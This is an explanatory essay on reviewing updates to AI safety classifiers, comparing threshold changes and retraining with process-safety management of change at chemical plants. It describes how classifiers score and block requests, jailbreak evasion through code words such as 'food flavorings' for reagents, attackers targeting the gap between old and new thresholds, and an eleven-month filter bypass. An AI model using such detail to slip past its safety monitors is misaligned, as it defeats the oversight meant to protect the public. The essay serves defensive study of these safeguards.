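# Management of change for retraining and threshold updates of safety classifiers

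## What changes when a safety classifier is updated?

A safety classifier is a model that scores the inputs or outputs of another AI system for harm, so that the system can block, reroute or log them. Developers run such classifiers alongside chatbots and coding agents, mostly to keep a few dangerous kinds of help, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, from the small number of people who would misuse it. The classifier is often a language model itself. Anthropic builds its classifiers from its Claude models, either by prompting them for the task or by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on examples of the task. The main model is also trained to decline bad requests, and Anthropic's developer documentation treats these refusals and classifier blocks as different events.

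Developers often change their safety classifiers. They retrain them, which produces new weights (the numbers a model learns in training), they move the score at which the classifier acts, and they replace the models around it. Any of these changes can let through something the previous version stopped. Refineries and chemical plants have a similar problem with their safety equipment, and they handle it with management of change, a formal review and authorisation of each change before anyone makes it. How much of this practice carries over to AI depends on what an update alters, which is easiest to see by following a single request.

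### The path of a request

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a very capable model, to the public on June 9, 2026, with unusually strict classifiers. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, these classifiers cover memory, web search results and files as well as the user's question. If someone asks about a virus, text that they never typed can therefore trigger a block.

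Next comes a score. A detailed public description of the scoring exists for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, where Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, set out a system with two stages. The first stage is a linear probe: a weighted sum over the guarded model's activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes while it writes a reply. The model has computed them anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing and can run on every exchange. It gives a score at each token (a word or piece of a word), and the system smooths these scores with a moving average so that one odd word does not set it off. If the result passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a second stage, a larger classifier that Anthropic fine-tuned from its small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two:

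final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

These scores are logits, which have no upper or lower limit. A score of 0 corresponds to an estimated 50% probability of harm, and higher scores correspond to higher probabilities. The classifier acts when the final score is at or above the threshold. For example, using invented numbers, if the probe score is 2 and the classifier score is −1, the final score is 1.10 − 0.45 = 0.65. A threshold of 0.5 flags this exchange, and a threshold of 0.8 lets it through. In a month of live traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. OpenAI also screens in two steps, as Cunningham and colleagues note, but its first step looks for high-harm topics, whereas Anthropic's looks for jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get around the safeguards.

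If the score stays below the threshold, the user gets the answer and never learns that a classifier was there. Otherwise the classifier fires, and what the system does next is called the fallback. On the Fable models, the fallback currently depends on the subject. A flagged biology question goes to Claude Opus 5, a less capable model, and a flagged request about offensive hacking goes to the older Opus 4.8. An attempt to extract the model's hidden reasoning gets no answer from any model. The fallback also depends on how the user reached the model. The DeepLearning.AI article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on the API, the interface outside programs use to connect to Claude, the same flag led to an outright refusal unless the customer had turned a fallback on.

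### Misses and false positives

Classifiers make two kinds of mistake. The miss rate is the share of harmful items that the classifier lets through, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Suppose a classifier screens one million requests, of which 100 are harmful. It catches 95 of the harmful requests and flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
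|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier has a miss rate of 5% and a false positive rate of 1%. Because harmful requests are so rare, more than 99 of every 100 flags fall on harmless users. A commercial product could hardly operate with that many false flags. A million requests would produce about 10,000 flags, compared with about 500 at the 0.05% flag rate of the Sonnet 4.5 system.

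The 95% detection rate in the example is close to a published one. Anthropic reported that its classifier for nuclear weapons queries caught 94.8% of them in preliminary testing, with no false positives. That test used synthetic conversations, where testers can know which requests are harmful. Calculating a miss rate requires this knowledge, including for requests the classifier passed. Nobody has it for live traffic, so testers use a substitute. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Fable 5 assessed each of its own conversations after replying. At a 1% false positive rate, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged. The resulting 22% miss rate is relative to that classifier, so it excludes harm that both systems overlooked.

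Developers usually set thresholds by flag rate, which is easier to measure than miss rate. For several of their tests, Cunningham and colleagues chose a flag rate of 0.1% on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and set the threshold at the score that produced it. This is a sensible way to compare classifiers while keeping the burden on ordinary users equal. But a retrained classifier can have the same flag rate as its predecessor and a different miss rate, which only a separate test on harmful material would reveal.

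### What can change

Seven things can change: the threshold, the training data, the written policy behind the labels, the classifier's architecture, the guarded model, the fallback, and the traffic through the classifier.

Moving the threshold is the simplest of these changes. It needs no new weights, and it trades false positives against false negatives. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block on purpose in order to miss fewer harmful ones. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A developer can widen such a margin by lowering the threshold, or by relabelling training examples and retraining the classifier.

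Developers often add new training data because someone has found a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes one method, in which a language model writes many variations on the attack and the developer trains the classifier to block them. This works well against similar attacks but less well against unfamiliar ones. The retrained classifier then scores every request, including the many unrelated to the jailbreak.

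The training data is based on a written policy, which Anthropic calls a constitution, that specifies which uses the classifier should block and which it should allow. Anthropic generates training examples from this policy, so an edit to it changes the data and then the classifier's weights. When the company narrowed Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026, it made the changes in that order. The policy's classification of some requests can also change without an edit. Anthropic's cybersecurity policy has four categories: prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use, and benign use. It treats the discovery of software vulnerabilities as high-risk if other widely available models cannot easily find them. Whenever a competitor releases a better model, some requests therefore move to a lower-risk category, and a classifier trained on the earlier labels is out of date.

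A new architecture can change which text a classifier evaluates. Anthropic's first design scored requests and replies separately. Attackers exploited this by telling the model to use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents, so that the reply looked harmless by itself. The later design scores the reply together with the request. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the finished system refuses 0.05% of harmless queries, a rate 87% lower than the original system's. The later design also works in two stages, with a probe choosing which exchanges go to a second classifier. If the probe gives a harmful exchange a low score, the second classifier has no chance to correct the error.

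The guarded model, the fallback and the traffic are easier to overlook because a developer can change any of them without changing the classifier's weights.

If the guarded model is replaced with a more capable one, the classifier from the table may still miss 5 harmful requests in 100, but each of those five now gets a better answer. Anthropic's help page also links safeguards to capability, describing them as "built to match the capabilities of a model". The classifier's accuracy can also change. A classifier that scores replies has to score a new style of writing. A probe is affected more, because its inputs are the internal activations of one particular model. After the guarded model changes, the old probe weights multiply numbers that no longer mean the same thing, so the developer has to fit the probe again.

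The effect of a flag depends on the fallback, which is how the system handles flagged requests. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic sent flagged requests to Opus 4.8. By August, it sent flagged biology requests to Opus 5 instead, so a flag on a biology question now withholds only the capabilities that Fable 5 has and Opus 5 lacks. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) justifies the change on the grounds that Opus 5 is less capable in biology than Fable 5. That may well be right, but testing the classifier can't confirm it because it is a claim about Opus 5. A change to the fallback can also affect what users are told. According to another DeepLearning.AI article, *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic revised its handling of requests about building highly capable AI soon after launch so that it would notify users of each refusal or switch of model.

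The same classifier behaves differently when the mix of requests in its traffic changes. Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, while the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw the model fall back on roughly 8% of the tasks in its benchmark index. The comparison is loose because sessions and tasks are different units, but benchmark questions clearly differ from everyday use. Traffic can also stop reaching the classifier's blocking function. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that a setting meant for internal use switched off both blocking and logging on contractors' traffic for eleven months. Anthropic's later review found no clearly concerning misuse. The failure did not involve the classifier's weights, and testing the classifier on a standard set of prompts would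 not have caught it.

### The classifier as a barrier

In process safety, the discipline of preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases at industrial plants, a barrier is a measure that stops a hazard from causing harm or limits the harm, such as a relief valve on a pressure vessel. A safety classifier fits this description when the model behind it could do real damage, and Anthropic's own assessment is that Fable 5 could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon. Anthropic also treats the classifiers as barriers when it decides how to release models. It released Fable 5 to everyone but gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, only to a small group of partners. Like a plant's barriers, the classifier is one of several layers, and Anthropic's 2025 document also lists monitoring after the fact, access controls and rewards for people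 who report jailbreaks. Unlike a relief valve, a classifier faces attackers who search for its weaknesses, so it can become less effective even if nobody changes anything.

Anthropic made three rounds of changes to its safeguards in twelve weeks. It had a new cybersecurity classifier for Fable 5 three weeks after launch and a new biology classifier by August 6. On September 1 it released Fable 5.1 and, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports, adjusted its safety interventions again. The biology update reached Anthropic's own apps first, with the versions on Amazon's and Google's clouds to follow, so for a time the protection depended on where a customer had bought access.

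After an update, harmless requests that are wrongly blocked are easier to notice than harmful requests that get through. A programmer whose harmless request is blocked sees a notice, and Anthropic asks such users to send feedback. Someone who gets dangerous help has no reason to report it. The announcement of the August biology update shows a similar imbalance. It reports an 85% reduction in fallbacks, but on missed harmful requests it offers only an assurance that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful content.

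If an update halved the false positive rate and doubled the miss rate, about 5,000 fewer harmless users would be blocked across the same million requests, and anyone watching the complaints would notice within a day. The number of harmful requests that get through would rise from 5 to 10. If the update had only doubled the miss rate, total flags would have fallen from 10,094 to 10,089, a change too small to distinguish from ordinary variation in traffic.

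Monitoring can recover some of what the classifier misses. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment, in use since June 2026, has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. Developers also pay people to attack the system (red-teaming), but even a big effort yields few vulnerabilities. Cunningham and colleagues recorded five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts on an earlier two-stage system and one in 198,000 attempts on the version with the probe. The rate fell from 0.0088 to 0.0051 per thousand attempts. Yet at the old rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 1.7 vulnerabilities on average and, if discoveries occur at random, one or none almost half the time. Even after more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, that count alone cannot show whether the newer system was harder to break.

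## What does process safety require before a barrier is modified?

Chemical plant operators, like AI developers, can't rely on experience to reveal a weakened barrier. A relief valve may go its whole working life without an emergency, so a change that weakens it can go unnoticed for years. Operators therefore review changes before making them. The 1974 explosion at Flixborough, England, did more than any other accident to establish this practice.

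The plant belonged to Nypro UK and processed cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, in six reactors connected in a row. When one reactor cracked that spring, Nypro removed it and joined its neighbours with a temporary pipe to keep production going. Its engineers checked that the pipe could carry the flow, but nobody calculated the forces that pressure would put on a bent pipe held between flexible joints. The pipe gave way about two months later, and the escaping cyclohexane formed a large cloud and exploded. According to the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), 28 workers died. They included all 18 people in the control room, where the windows shattered and the roof collapsed.

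The European Economic Community developed its Seveso Directive on major industrial hazards after Flixborough and other accidents of the 1970s. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, issued its own rule 18 years after Flixborough. OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992) explains that changes need regulating because many of the incidents the agency had reviewed "resulted from some type of change to the process". It names Flixborough as the example. This finding is about accidents, so the share of all changes that go wrong could still be very small.

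### The US rule, step by step

The rule, section 1910.119 of title 29 of the Code of Federal Regulations (29 CFR 1910.119), applies to processes that hold more than a set quantity of certain dangerous chemicals. Paragraph (l) of the current text, eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, covers management of change. It requires employers to have written procedures for changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, and for changes to facilities that affect a covered process. The procedures must address five matters before any change.

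1. **Technical basis.** This is the engineering case that the change will do what its proposer expects. At Flixborough it would have included the missing calculation of forces on the pipe.
2. **Impact on safety and health.** Paragraph (l) names no method for assessing this. For full hazard analyses, the rule elsewhere lists several, from a checklist to a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team works through the plant looking for ways it could depart from its intended operation.
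3. **Operating procedures.** If the change alters what operators should do, someone has to rewrite their instructions.
4. **Time period.** The rule has no exemption for temporary changes. Nypro's pipe would have needed the same review as a permanent one, and a stated period of use.
5. **Authorisation.** The employer decides who must approve which changes. The paragraph sets no minimum rank and does not require the approver to be independent of the proposer.

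OSHA received more than 175 comments on its proposed rule and reported none on these five points, but companies did argue about the scope. Air Products and Chemicals pointed out that the draft seemed to cover only physical changes, and that a new operating procedure deserved the same scrutiny as new piping. OSHA agreed and added the word "procedures". It also accepted a request from steelmakers and others to exclude building changes that don't affect the process inside.

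After a change is approved, the employer must still inform and train everyone whose job it affects, including maintenance staff and contractors, before start-up. Some companies wanted to limit this duty to operators, but OSHA refused because a contractor who hasn't heard about a change may cause an accident by doing the job as before.

The employer must also update the operating procedures and what the rule calls process safety information, which includes the hazards of the chemicals, the safe upper and lower limits for pressure and temperature, the design basis of the relief system, and the automatic safety systems. The next review starts from these records, so an error left in them can mislead someone who proposes a different change years later.

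If a modification is significant enough to change the process safety information, paragraph (i) also requires a pre-startup safety review. Before any highly hazardous chemical enters the process, the employer must confirm that the construction and equipment match the design specifications, that adequate operating, maintenance and emergency procedures are in place, that every operator has completed training, and that the modified plant meets the requirements of paragraph (l). The earlier review covered only the proposal, and the crew can install the wrong valve even when the approved design is sound.

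### Replacement in kind

Plants constantly replace gaskets, pumps and sensors. If each replacement needed a full review, reviewers would have little time for the changes that matter. OSHA's draft therefore exempted "replacements in kind", but it did not define the term, and Johnson Wax asked what it meant. OSHA adopted Exxon's proposed definition almost word for word, as "a replacement which satisfies the design specification". Exxon added that the term did not mean a part of the same brand and model number.

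Checking a replacement part against a written specification is more reliable than comparing it with the old part. Comparison could reject a pressure sensor from another manufacturer even though it meets every requirement. It could also accept an identical copy of an old valve when the plant has changed its process and the specification now calls for a larger one. A second person can also check a part against a written specification, whereas "it's basically the same" rests on the judgement of whoever is fitting the part.

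The exemption therefore depends on the quality of the specification. Suppose the specification for a pressure sensor gives its range and accuracy but not its response time. A slower sensor would meet the specification, skip the review and weaken the barrier. Replacing equipment to the original specification can also preserve a design flaw. In 2010, Dow replaced a cooler at its plant in Plaquemine, Louisiana. It could have removed the need to vent ethylene oxide, a toxic and flammable chemical, into a nearby drum at that time, according to the CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Releases Investigation Report on the 2023 Explosion* (2026). Dow kept the arrangement, and it made an explosion in 2023 more severe. Whether or not Dow classed the new cooler as a replacement in kind, such an exemption removes one occasion to question the original design.

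### Rules for automatic shutdown systems

The international standard IEC 61511 adds more detailed requirements for one class of barrier, safety instrumented systems. These consist of sensors, a logic solver (the computer that determines whether to act) and final elements such as shutdown valves. Like a safety classifier, such a system compares a measurement with a threshold and acts on the result. The clauses described here come from the first edition, published by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2003). According to *New Requirements of the IEC 61511* (Iddir, 2019), the 2016 edition made substantive changes, which are larger for some phases of a system's life than for others.

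Anyone who wants to modify the system must first identify the hazards that the work may affect and analyse its impact on functional safety, the system's ability to keep the process safe. If the analysis finds an effect on safety, the work goes back to the earliest affected phase of the safety life cycle, which runs from hazard assessment through safety requirements, design and validation to operation. Correcting a programming error might require a return only to the software phase. Changing the pressure at which the system shuts the plant down alters a safety requirement, so the engineers have to go back to the requirements and redo whatever depends on them.

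In *Should Functional Safety impact assessments be undertaken when changing a SIS?*, the industrial automation supplier ABB divides this work between a competent person or team, who writes the assessment, and another competent and independent person, who reviews and approves it. This is stricter than the OSHA paragraph, under which a plant manager could in principle approve his own proposal.

The IEC standard also requires the plant to keep records of tests showing that a modification works as intended, and of tests showing that it has not harmed the unmodified parts. Software engineers call the latter regression tests. A change to the application logic requires a full proof test, which exercises the whole chain from sensor to valve, unless appropriate review and partial testing ensure that the engineers implemented the change correctly.

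A note in the standard extends the review to changes outside the safety system. Engineers should check whether changes to the ordinary control system, to other equipment or to operating conditions will alter the nature or frequency of demands, the occasions on which the safety system has to act. The arithmetic shows why:

frequency of accidents = frequency of demands × probability that the system fails on demand

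If a safety system fails on 1 demand in 100 and the process makes one demand every ten years, the plant can expect an accident about once in 1,000 years. If a new raw material makes the process less stable and demands rise to one a year, the plant can expect an accident about once in 100 years. The safety system is as reliable as before and would still pass the same tests.

Bypasses need their own rules. A barrier is in bypass when it is installed but switched off, whether on purpose or by accident. Plants need bypasses because testing a pressure sensor with the shutdown system live may shut down the plant. The IEC standard requires maintenance procedures to specify what extra protection the plant needs while a system is in bypass. Operators must learn how every bypass switch works and when they may use it. After validation, and before the hazard is present again, staff must return all bypasses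 to normal and remove any "forces", which are signals manually fixed at a set value. Periodic inspections check for unauthorised modifications.

A properly managed bypass has substitute protection while it lasts. It also has a planned end, because the OSHA rule requires employers to consider the time period for a change. The setting that left Anthropic's contractor traffic unfiltered for eleven months was a bypass in the process-safety sense.

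### Raising a trip from 10 to 11 bar

A vessel might be rated for 12 bar and have a high-pressure trip, an automatic shutdown that closes the feed valve when the pressure reaches 10 bar. The trip keeps firing when nothing is wrong, and each of these nuisance trips stops production for a day, so someone proposes raising the setting to 11 bar. The change takes a minute and needs no new hardware. The proposal looks harmless because the new setting is still below the vessel's rating.

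It isn't a replacement in kind, because the approved setting is 10 bar. It also halves the margin between the trip and the rating, from 2 bar to 1. The vessel needs this margin because the pressure goes on rising while the sensor responds and the valve closes, and because the sensor may read low. If the pressure rises at a steady rate, then:

peak pressure = trip setting + sensor error + (rate of rise × response time)

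With invented but reasonable numbers, assume the sensor can read up to 0.3 bar low, the pressure rises by 0.1 bar per second in the worst credible case, and the shutdown takes 8 seconds. At the old setting, the pressure peaks at 10 + 0.3 + 0.8 = 11.1 bar, which is 0.9 bar below the vessel's rating. At the new setting, it peaks at 11 + 0.3 + 0.8 = 12.1 bar, which exceeds the 12 bar rating. The new setting is still 1 bar below the rating, half the original margin, but the trip can no longer keep the pressure within the rating in the worst credible case.

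The same numbers give the longest response time that the plant can tolerate. It falls from (2 − 0.3) / 0.1 = 17 seconds at the old setting to (1 − 0.3) / 0.1 = 7 seconds at the new one. The drop is more than half because the sensor error uses up 0.3 bar at either setting. A valve that takes 8 seconds to close was comfortably fast enough before and is now too slow, even though the valve hasn't changed. The loss is greater if the hazard is a runaway reaction, in which the pressure climbs faster as it rises. The pressure then takes longer to go from 10 to 11 bar than from 11 to 12, so the proposal gives up the half of the margin that provides more time.

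The review would have to establish the following:

| Matter | What the review must show |
|---|---|
| Technical basis | Why the pressure reaches 10 bar in normal running, why curing the cause would not be enough, and how fast the pressure could rise in the worst credible case |
| Safety impact | That the peak stays below 12 bar with half the margin gone, and that the plant does not now depend on the relief valve for events the trip used to stop |
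| Procedures | What operators should do between 10 and 11 bar, where the plant used to shut itself down |
| Time period | Whether the new setting is permanent or a trial, and on what date a trial ends |
| Authorisation | Approval from a competent person who does not answer for production targets |
| Training | That operators, maintenance staff and affected contractors know the new setting before start-up |
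| Records | New entries for the trip setting, the safe limits if they change, and the maximum closing time that the valve must meet in future tests |
| Re-testing | That the whole chain from sensor to valve acts at 11 bar, and acts in time |

The first row is where I would expect most such proposals to fail.

A noisy sensor or a badly tuned controller may be causing the nuisance trips. The IEC standard requires plants to monitor the causes of false trips, so the plant should already have evidence of the cause. If the controller is at fault, repairing it would stop the false trips and keep the 2 bar.

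The proposal also has a safety argument in its favor. Amoco told OSHA during the rulemaking that shutdowns and start-ups are "inherently dangerous operations" that refineries try to avoid. An unnecessary trip therefore creates some of the risk it is meant to prevent. The review has to weigh that risk against the lost margin, with figures for both.

### A review that stayed on paper

On November 12, 2024, a reactor exploded at Givaudan's caramel colouring factory in Louisville, Kentucky, killing two employees and seriously injuring three. D.D. Williamson had previously owned the factory. Much of the CSB's investigation, published in 2026, concerns management of change that the factory began but did not finish.

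A vent valve on Reactor 6 had failed in the closed position. Pressure and temperature rose, and the sugar inside began to decompose faster and faster. The emergency relief system opened as designed at 75 psi (about 5.2 bar), the most the reactor could safely hold, but it would have had to be four times larger to prevent the rupture. The highest pressure recorded before the reactor ruptured was 237 psi (about 16.3 bar).

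People at the factory had once known about a hazard of this kind. After a fatal explosion there in 2003, D.D. Williamson adopted a management of change policy. In 2012 it tested how one of its products reacted when overheated, and the results led it to fit larger relief systems to Reactors 3 and 4. It carried out a management of change review for Reactor 3 but not for Reactor 4. The review included an instruction to update the hazard study, but the boxes for "Action Taken" and "Date of Completion" on the form are empty.

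By 2021, when the factory designed the installation of Reactors 5 and 6, nobody on the project knew about the 2012 tests or the reason for the larger relief systems. The factory did open a management of change review this time, and the review identified the need for a hazard analysis, but managers skipped it because the design was a copy of Reactor 2.

The factory applied the reasoning behind replacement in kind without the specification that justifies it. It had no record of why Reactor 2's relief system was the size it was, and Reactor 6 matched an existing reactor that nobody could show was adequate. The CSB concluded that a full hazard analysis would have been a key opportunity to catch the error. It also found that the factory had not made anyone effectively responsible for making sure staff followed the policy.

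### Changes that never reach a review

Accident investigations like this one show how reviews fail, but not how often they succeed. The CSB investigates plants after serious accidents, and a review that stops a bad change leaves no accident to investigate. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry group, wrote in 2007 that process safety management was "widely credited" with reducing major accident risk. That is informed opinion about a whole programme, and management of change is one part of it, so we can't tell from it how much the reviews contribute. The group also observed that many organisations had stagnated after an initial surge of activity, and that some had settled for the cheapest way to comply.

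A review also can't help if nobody recognises that there is a change to review. At U.S. Steel's coke works in Clairton, Pennsylvania, workers had been cleaning the seats of gas valves (the surfaces the valves seal against) with pressurised water for at least three years, without a written procedure. On August 11, 2025, they closed or nearly closed a valve while washing it, and water filled the space between its two gates. The valve's cast-iron body, rated for 50 psi (about 3.4 bar), burst and released flammable gas, which exploded, killing two people and injuring 11 (CSB, *Fatal Coke Oven Gas Explosion at U.S. Steel Clairton Coke Works*, 2026).

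The CSB attributes the accident to the missing procedure and hazard analysis, among other causes, rather than to a failure in management of change. But a new way of cleaning a valve is a change of procedure, a category that Air Products had persuaded OSHA to add. According to Chemical Processing's *Lessons from the 2025 Clairton Coke Explosion*, U.S. Steel said that it had since improved its management of change programme to assess procedural changes better.

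Slow drift is even harder for a change procedure to catch, because there may be no deliberate change for anyone to file a request about. At Dow's Plaquemine plant, nitrogen was supposed to fill a section of relief piping so that nothing in it could burn. The nitrogen leaked away over time and air replaced it, without Dow knowing. When ethylene oxide got into the pipe in July 2023, it ignited. The CSB recommended that Dow find every ethylene oxide line that needed such protection but lacked continuous monitoring, and either eliminate the line or protect and monitor it.

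Approved changes can also add up to drift. If the trip in the example goes from 10 to 11 bar this year and to 11.5 bar the next, each step looks small compared with the previous setting, but together they remove three-quarters of the original margin. Reviewers can guard against this by comparing each proposal with the original design as well as the current setting. The OSHA rule partly addresses the problem by requiring employers to update and revalidate the hazard analysis of each process at least every five years, so that it matches the current plant. The Louisville factory did no such analysis of its first four reactors after 2008. The OSHA rule did not cover it, and it had left a similar federal programme in 2007 by cutting its ammonia stock below the legal threshold.

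Staff changes can also weaken a barrier, as the forgotten tests at Louisville show, but paragraph (l) does not list them among the changes it covers. The CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report on Toxic Hydrogen Fluoride Incidents* calls on OSHA to extend the requirement to organisational changes that affect process safety, including reorganisations, staffing changes and budget cuts.

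## Why is retraining a different kind of change from moving a threshold?

Raising a safety classifier's threshold is much like raising a pressure trip from 10 to 11 bar. The equipment stays the same, and a reviewer can work out beforehand what the new setting will let through. Retraining is more like fitting a new sensor that reads some pressures higher than the old one did and others lower, in a pattern nobody can write down.

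### Raising a threshold only releases flagged items

If the weights stay fixed, a request gets the same score before and after a threshold change. Suppose a developer raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8. Requests that score below 0.5 still pass, and requests that score 0.8 or more are still flagged. Only the requests in between change, all from flagged to passing. This is true of every possible request, including those nobody has sent yet.

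In the earlier example, 100 of the one million requests were harmful. The classifier missed 5 of them and had a false positive rate of 1%. Suppose the higher threshold cuts the false positive rate to 0.2% and raises the misses to 10.

| | Flagged at old threshold | Flagged at new threshold | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 90 | 5 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 2,000 | 7,999 |
| Total | 10,094 | 2,090 | 8,004 |

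This threshold change unblocks about 1,600 harmless requests for each extra harmful one it lets through. That might be a good trade for insults but a terrible one for help with biological weapons. The developer can see this trade before making the change. If the system stored its scores, a simple query lists all 8,004 affected requests, and people can read them or pass them to a stronger classifier. These requests are also a good place to look for harm, because about 1 in 1,600 is harmful, compared with 1 in 200,000 of those that the old threshold let through.

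The list covers only past traffic, and an attacker who learns of the change can aim for the gap between the two thresholds. The list also depends on logging, which the setting on Anthropic's contractor traffic had switched off along with the blocking. Lowering a threshold can only add flags, but listing them requires stored scores for everything that passed, which is about 99% of traffic in this example. In a two-stage system, lowering the first threshold sends exchanges to a second classifier that has never scored them, so the developer has to run the second classifier on them to see the effect of the change.

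A threshold change can only trade one kind of error for the other. Retraining can reduce both, which is why developers do it.

### Retraining can move any item in either direction

After retraining, every request gets a new score. The developer can run the new version on stored requests and list the decisions that changed, as with a threshold change, but can infer little from that list about requests that weren't stored. A threshold change can cause new misses only among requests that score between the old and new settings, whereas a retrained classifier could miss any request the old version flagged, even one it gave the highest score.

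The usual summary figures can hide this completely. Suppose the old and new versions each catch 950 of 1,000 harmful test items:

| | New version catches | New version misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version caught | 920 | 30 | 950 |
| Old version missed | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

Both versions have a miss rate of 5%, but the new one misses 30 items that the old one caught. These are negative flips, items that the old version classified correctly and the new version gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong et al., 2020) used the term for the same problem in image classification. The negative flip rate is usually the share of previously correct items that flip, here 30 of 950, or 3.2%. Prediction churn counts changed decisions in both directions, so it is 60 of 1,000, or 6%.

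The totals don't reveal either number. Two versions that each miss 50 of 1,000 items could have no negative flips or as many as 50. All the totals give is the difference:

change in misses = negative flips − newly caught items

Some churn is desirable. The 2023 paper *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* points out that the purpose of an update is to turn wrong predictions into right ones. But 30 new catches don't make up for 30 new misses if the misses are all variations on one jailbreak, because an attacker needs only one method that works, and a method that used to fail may now succeed every time.

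Measured flip rates for language models are high enough to worry about. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) used five versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to label online comments and GitHub discussions as toxic or non-toxic, and treated each pair of versions as a possible update. Across these pairs, 10.9% of individual predictions went from right to wrong. Of the updates that raised accuracy, 87.9% still turned at least one correct prediction wrong.

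Two other results matter more for safety. In the GitHub data, 90% of the negative flips were on toxic discussions, which made up only 42.5% of the set, so most of the flips were new misses. And 63.8% of the flips were on items where the model had seemed certain, giving the same answer in all 20 repeated runs. A developer who rechecked only the borderline items after an update would overlook most of the flips.

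These models are old, the GitHub set has only 174 discussions, and some of the updates changed the training method as well as the data, so the 10.9% figure is a poor guide to what a modern safety classifier would do. Newer models still show the effect, though. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared successive versions of open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the five updates it focused on, average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 percentage points. On a set of programming problems called MBPP, each update still broke between 17 and 40 answers, out of 121 to 296 that had been correct, which is more than 5% in every case. The old model's confidence helped to predict flips on multiple-choice questions but was much less useful on code. Programming isn't harm detection, so the exact rates won't transfer, but updates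 that improve a safety classifier's average accuracy will probably also break some individual answers.

Training methods can reduce flips. Yan and colleagues' method gives extra weight to examples that the old version classified correctly, so the new version learns to keep those answers. *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* (2018) reports that training two copies of a network to match each other's predictions cut churn by 35%, leaving about two-thirds of it in place.

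### Old thresholds on new weights

Retraining can also make the old threshold wrong. A new version might rank every request in the same order as its predecessor but score each one 0.1 lower. It would separate harmful requests from harmless ones just as well, but if the threshold stayed at 0.8, every request that used to score between 0.8 and 0.9 would now get through. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 would restore the old behaviour exactly, but someone would have to know that the scores had shifted.

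*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) warned that a manually set threshold may become invalid when a model updates on new data. Retraining usually shifts the scores and also changes the order in which the classifier ranks inputs.

Retraining can move items across a fixed threshold in both directions, which no single threshold change can do. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) used the Perspective API, a service that scores text for toxicity, to rescore about 100,000 prompts it had first scored before September 2020. With the threshold kept at 0.5, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, which is roughly what raising the threshold would do, but 232 went from non-toxic to toxic. The service's maintainers said that they couldn't notify users of every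 model update and that scores might change unannounced.

This matters most to customers who set their own cut-offs. OpenAI's moderation service returns a yes-or-no flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harm. A forum might block posts that score above 0.8 for violence and send those between 0.4 and 0.8 to a human moderator. If an upgrade lowers the scores, some posts that the forum used to block will go to the moderators, and some that the moderators used to check will appear on the site, even though the forum hasn't changed anything. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide says that the company plans to keep upgrading the underlying model, so custom policies based on the scores "may need recalibration over time".

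OpenAI has also said that the problem should become smaller. When the company introduced the current model, Kivlichan promised in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* that scores would be "significantly more consistent across future moderation models". That promise has hardly been tested. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), dated June 2, still describes the September 2024 version. A customer who chose a cut-off in 2024 may never have needed to revisit it, and may have forgotten how to do so by the time the next version arrives.

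People also adapt to a classifier. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes an experiment in which people worked with an AI adviser and learned when to trust it. Halfway through, the researchers replaced the adviser with one that was right 85% of the time instead of 80%. The team's performance got worse if the new adviser made errors where the old one had been reliable. The forum's moderators could have the same trouble with a more accurate classifier.

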